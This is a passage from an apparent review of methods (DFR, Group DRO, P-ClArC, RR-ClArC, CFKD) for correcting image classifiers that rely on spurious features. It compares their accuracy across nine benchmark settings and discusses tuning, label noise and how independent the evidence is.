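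Each small group has ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Follicles has 1,507 images, too few to resample, so it kept its natural imbalance. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

For each of the nine settings, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and then corrected it with every method. Most of the test sets have at least 165 images in every group. The exception is again Follicles, whose whole test set has about 150 images.

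### Three methods that do not need a CAV

Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the network to minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It also adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392, so training concentrates on the small groups. A large network can still memorise eight images, so Group DRO also needs strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Developers normally use the method to train a network from scratch, but Delzer and Bender applied it to the biased networks.

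Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the valid features and that the last layer merely gives the spurious ones too much weight. The main variant, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also used, takes the balanced images from the validation set. Delzer and Bender took them from the training set instead, which gave them 8 images per group, or 32 in total, and 372 for Follicles.

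CFKD creates new exceptions. It relies on a *counterfactual explainer*, a program that changes an image as little as possible until the network changes its answer. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explainer to change each image until the biased network, called the student, predicts the other class.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or an unbiased network, whether the true class has changed.
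3. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with the original label.
4. Train the student on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose the explainer replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, and the student now predicts "camel". The teacher still labels the image "cow", so CFKD adds it to the training data with that label. If the explainer instead gives the cow a hump and the teacher agrees that it is now a camel, CFKD discards the image.

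CFKD requires neither confounder labels nor advance knowledge of the spurious concept. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that it works even if the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Group DRO and DFR cannot run in that case because they need images from every group.

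In the 2026 comparison, the explainer used a diffusion model trained on the same biased images as the student. It made four new versions of each image, and the researchers then retrained only the student's last layer.

### Results with true confounder labels

The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst group accuracy, in per cent. All methods except CFKD used the true confounder labels. The last row is the mean over the nine settings.

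| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
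| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
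| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine settings, and RR-ClArC in two. RR-ClArC had a higher average than P-ClArC in every setting except asymmetric Camelyon17, though in two settings the difference was at most one point.

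CFKD's lead is smaller for the worst group, where it was best in four settings and RR-ClArC was best in three. On the networks biased by gender, RR-ClArC did slightly better than CFKD for the worst group on the symmetric version and almost as well on the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender's claim that only CFKD substantially improved these networks is therefore true of the averages but not of the worst group.

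#### The two versions of Camelyon17

On symmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%, the best result of any method. On the asymmetric version, its average barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the worst group rose by 13 points. CFKD also failed to improve the average there, and it lowered accuracy on the worst group. DFR had the highest average, 81.8%. Group DRO's average was less than a point lower, and its accuracy on the worst group was much higher than DFR's.

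Delzer and Bender inspected some of CFKD's altered tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong. Some changes affected the cells and others mainly the colour, and judging them properly would have required a pathologist. Poor tuning is a plausible explanation for RR-ClArC's result. P-ClArC reached 81.5% on the same network, so at least one layer probably contained a useful direction.

#### Why DFR changed so little

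In most settings, the biased network already classified all 32 of DFR's images correctly, because it had memorised them during its original training. The loss was therefore close to zero, which left DFR little to correct. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is only −0.001, compared with −0.5 for a probability of 0.5. On Follicles, the network initially classified 81.6% of the balanced images correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by 10 points.

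Delzer and Bender also suggest that retraining the last layer may not be enough when the features are as simple as brightness. CFKD's results are evidence against this, because CFKD also changed only the last layer yet reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, where DFR reached 52.1%. The earlier layers had therefore learned to represent the small square's brightness well enough, and DFR's main problem was the images it used.

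Group DRO had the same eight images per small group, but it also used the rest of the training data and could change every layer. Both Group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average in all nine settings. However, some of Group DRO's gains on symmetric Squares came with lower accuracy on the large groups. Strong weight decay may have contributed to this drop. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that general penalties on the weights, including weight decay, often suppress valid features along with spurious ones.

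#### Training time

DFR usually finished within a few epochs. P-ClArC needed at most 25 epochs of further training, or about one to two minutes. Group DRO often took several hundred epochs, though never more than two hours on these small datasets. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, each 10% to 100% slower than an ordinary one, and the researchers had to repeat the training for many combinations of settings. CFKD needed the most computation because it has to generate thousands of images.

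### Tuning with two images per group

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In the symmetric datasets, each large group has 98 validation images and each small group has two. One mistake in a small group lowers the average by 12.5 points, compared with about 0.26 points for one in a large group. The choice of version therefore depends largely on the four images in the small groups.

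A poorly corrected network that gets half of the images in each small group right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images from those groups right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. A good network with 90% accuracy on both small groups does so only 66% of the time.

The problem grows with the number of settings to try. DFR needed almost no tuning and Group DRO very little. P-ClArC required choosing the layer, the type of CAV and the class used to compute it. RR-ClArC also required choosing the form of the penalty and its strength λ, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10⁷. Small changes to these settings could drastically alter RR-ClArC's accuracy, and settings that worked well on one version of a dataset did not work well on the other.

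This hurt some of P-ClArC's results. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, projecting after the first layer did best in validation, but projecting after the sixth gave the best test accuracy. On Follicles, a classifier direction did best in validation and reached 76.6% on the test images, while a pattern direction with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%. Pattern directions were usually better in this comparison, consistent with the alignment tests described earlier, so a developer with few exceptions might do well to choose a pattern direction in advance.

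Cross-validation, the standard way to make more use of scarce data, uses each image for validation in turn. Here it would have provided ten validation images per small group instead of two. But it would have required retraining the biased network for each split, because the network had already memorised the eight training images.

Methods that train without group labels can still depend on them for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compared used group information to select the final model. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) avoids this by selecting with *worst-class accuracy*, which here is the lower of the two class accuracies. This would not help with the symmetric datasets, because a network that looks only at the spurious concept gets 98% of each class right.

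CFKD uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of the explainer's changes that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If changing the student's answer usually requires changing the animal, the student probably relies on the animal. This measure does not depend on a few rare images, but it requires a reliable teacher.

### Results with SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with confounder labels from SpRAy in the five settings where these labels were usable. They write that they left out symmetric CelebA Smiling, but they evidently meant the asymmetric version, for which they report neither label quality nor correction results. They report both for the symmetric version.

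The table shows average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy labels. CFKD is absent because it uses neither.

| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% → 52.1% | 61.3% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% → 68.8% | 77.1% → 76.8% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
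| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% → 54.0% | 56.3% → 59.6% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% → 77.5% | 81.0% → 77.0% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% → 76.1% | 79.2% → 73.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

Poor labels hurt RR-ClArC the most. Its accuracy fell by almost 12 points on Smiling and by 11 on Follicles, where the corrected network was less accurate than the uncorrected one. No other method fell below the uncorrected average in these five settings.

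On Smiling, the noisy labels still produced a good correction, so the CAV was not at fault. The mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse version. Among the 20 versions of RR-ClArC that scored highest in validation, the twelfth would have done about as well on the test images as the version chosen with true labels. On Follicles, validation accuracy was no longer a useful guide to test accuracy. A developer with limited time to check labels should therefore start with the validation images from the small groups.

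Wrong labels can also harm Group DRO. In tests on artificial data, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) found that this kind of training was sensitive to even a small share of wrong labels. Delzer and Bender's results are mixed, with worse performance on Camelyon17 and Follicles but better performance on symmetric Squares and Smiling.

The Squares results give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, so both sets of results should be nearly the same. Yet RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9 on the asymmetric one. A difference of this size between two methods in a single setting is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

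### How much CFKD's lead proves

CFKD's advantage over the other methods is often larger than that, but the comparison favoured it in several ways. Bender helped to develop both CFKD and SCE, the explainer it uses here. The researchers used mostly default settings for CFKD and tuned other methods extensively, but the defaults may have suited some of the datasets because earlier work on CFKD had already used them.

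The teacher is a bigger concern. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on a balanced version of each dataset in place of a human expert. They had refused to give DFR extra balanced images because that would be unfair to the other methods, yet CFKD benefited from such images through its teacher, both when labelling new images and when selecting the final model. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. Those labels are useful, but they add no new examples of the rare groups.

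*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) dealt with this problem differently. It gave DFR a small balanced set and added the same images to the training data of methods that had no separate use for them. DFR could then work as intended without having more data than the other methods.

A human teacher would not need a balanced dataset, but would have to judge 4,000 pictures if 1,000 images were each altered in four ways. Labelling the confounder directly would take only 1,000 judgements, but CFKD is still useful when nobody knows what the confounder is. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a teacher based on clusters prepared in advance as a more scalable alternative to a person.

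Bender and colleagues tested several teachers on a less biased version of Squares. The student improved when taught by a person, an unbiased network or a program that checked which part of the image had changed. With a teacher that answered at random, the student did no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from more images.

It is less clear how many teacher errors CFKD can tolerate. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, claims that it is in principle as robust to these errors as ordinary training is to wrong labels. But *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that when a method trains on edited images, accepting a single invalid edit can make the classifier ignore the valid feature, at least in a simplified linear model with noiseless data. In CFKD, the equivalent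 error would be for the teacher to label an image "cow" after the explainer had turned the cow into a camel. The effect may be much smaller in practice, because real images are noisy and deep networks are not linear.

The choice of explainer also matters. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older explainers on symmetric Camelyon17, average group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%. Without correction, it was 55.3%. On Smiling, one of the older explainers did almost as well as SCE.

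#### Is this independent evidence?

The 2026 study is not a fully independent replication of the 2025 paper on CFKD, since Delzer and Bender worked on both. The two papers report results identical to the decimal for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so these results almost certainly come from the same experiments. The asymmetric datasets and the SpRAy labels are new.

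DFR's results differ between the 2025 and 2026 papers in four of the five settings that both report. Its average fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. On symmetric CelebA Blond it fell from 77.5% to 73.1%, which moved DFR from above RR-ClArC to below it. The uncorrected result for Follicles also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%, so CFKD's improvement there shrank from 18.0 points to 11.4 even though its final accuracy was the same. Each setting used one network with no repeated runs, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain.

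The ranking of the methods could also change with more data or a better starting network. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images, and that DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster as the dataset grew but remained behind. In the 2025 results on symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD led DFR by 6.8 points with the ResNet-18. With UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images, it led by only 1.6 or 2.3 points, depending on how the researchers trained the network. They did not test RR-ClArC with UNI.

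Delzer and Bender knew of no earlier benchmark suite that included either RR-ClArC or CFKD. A fairer comparison would give every method the balanced images used to train CFKD's teacher. DFR could use them to retrain the last layer, and RR-ClArC could use them to compute the CAV and choose λ. The researchers could also train an ordinary network on these images alone to find out whether correcting the biased one was worth the effort.
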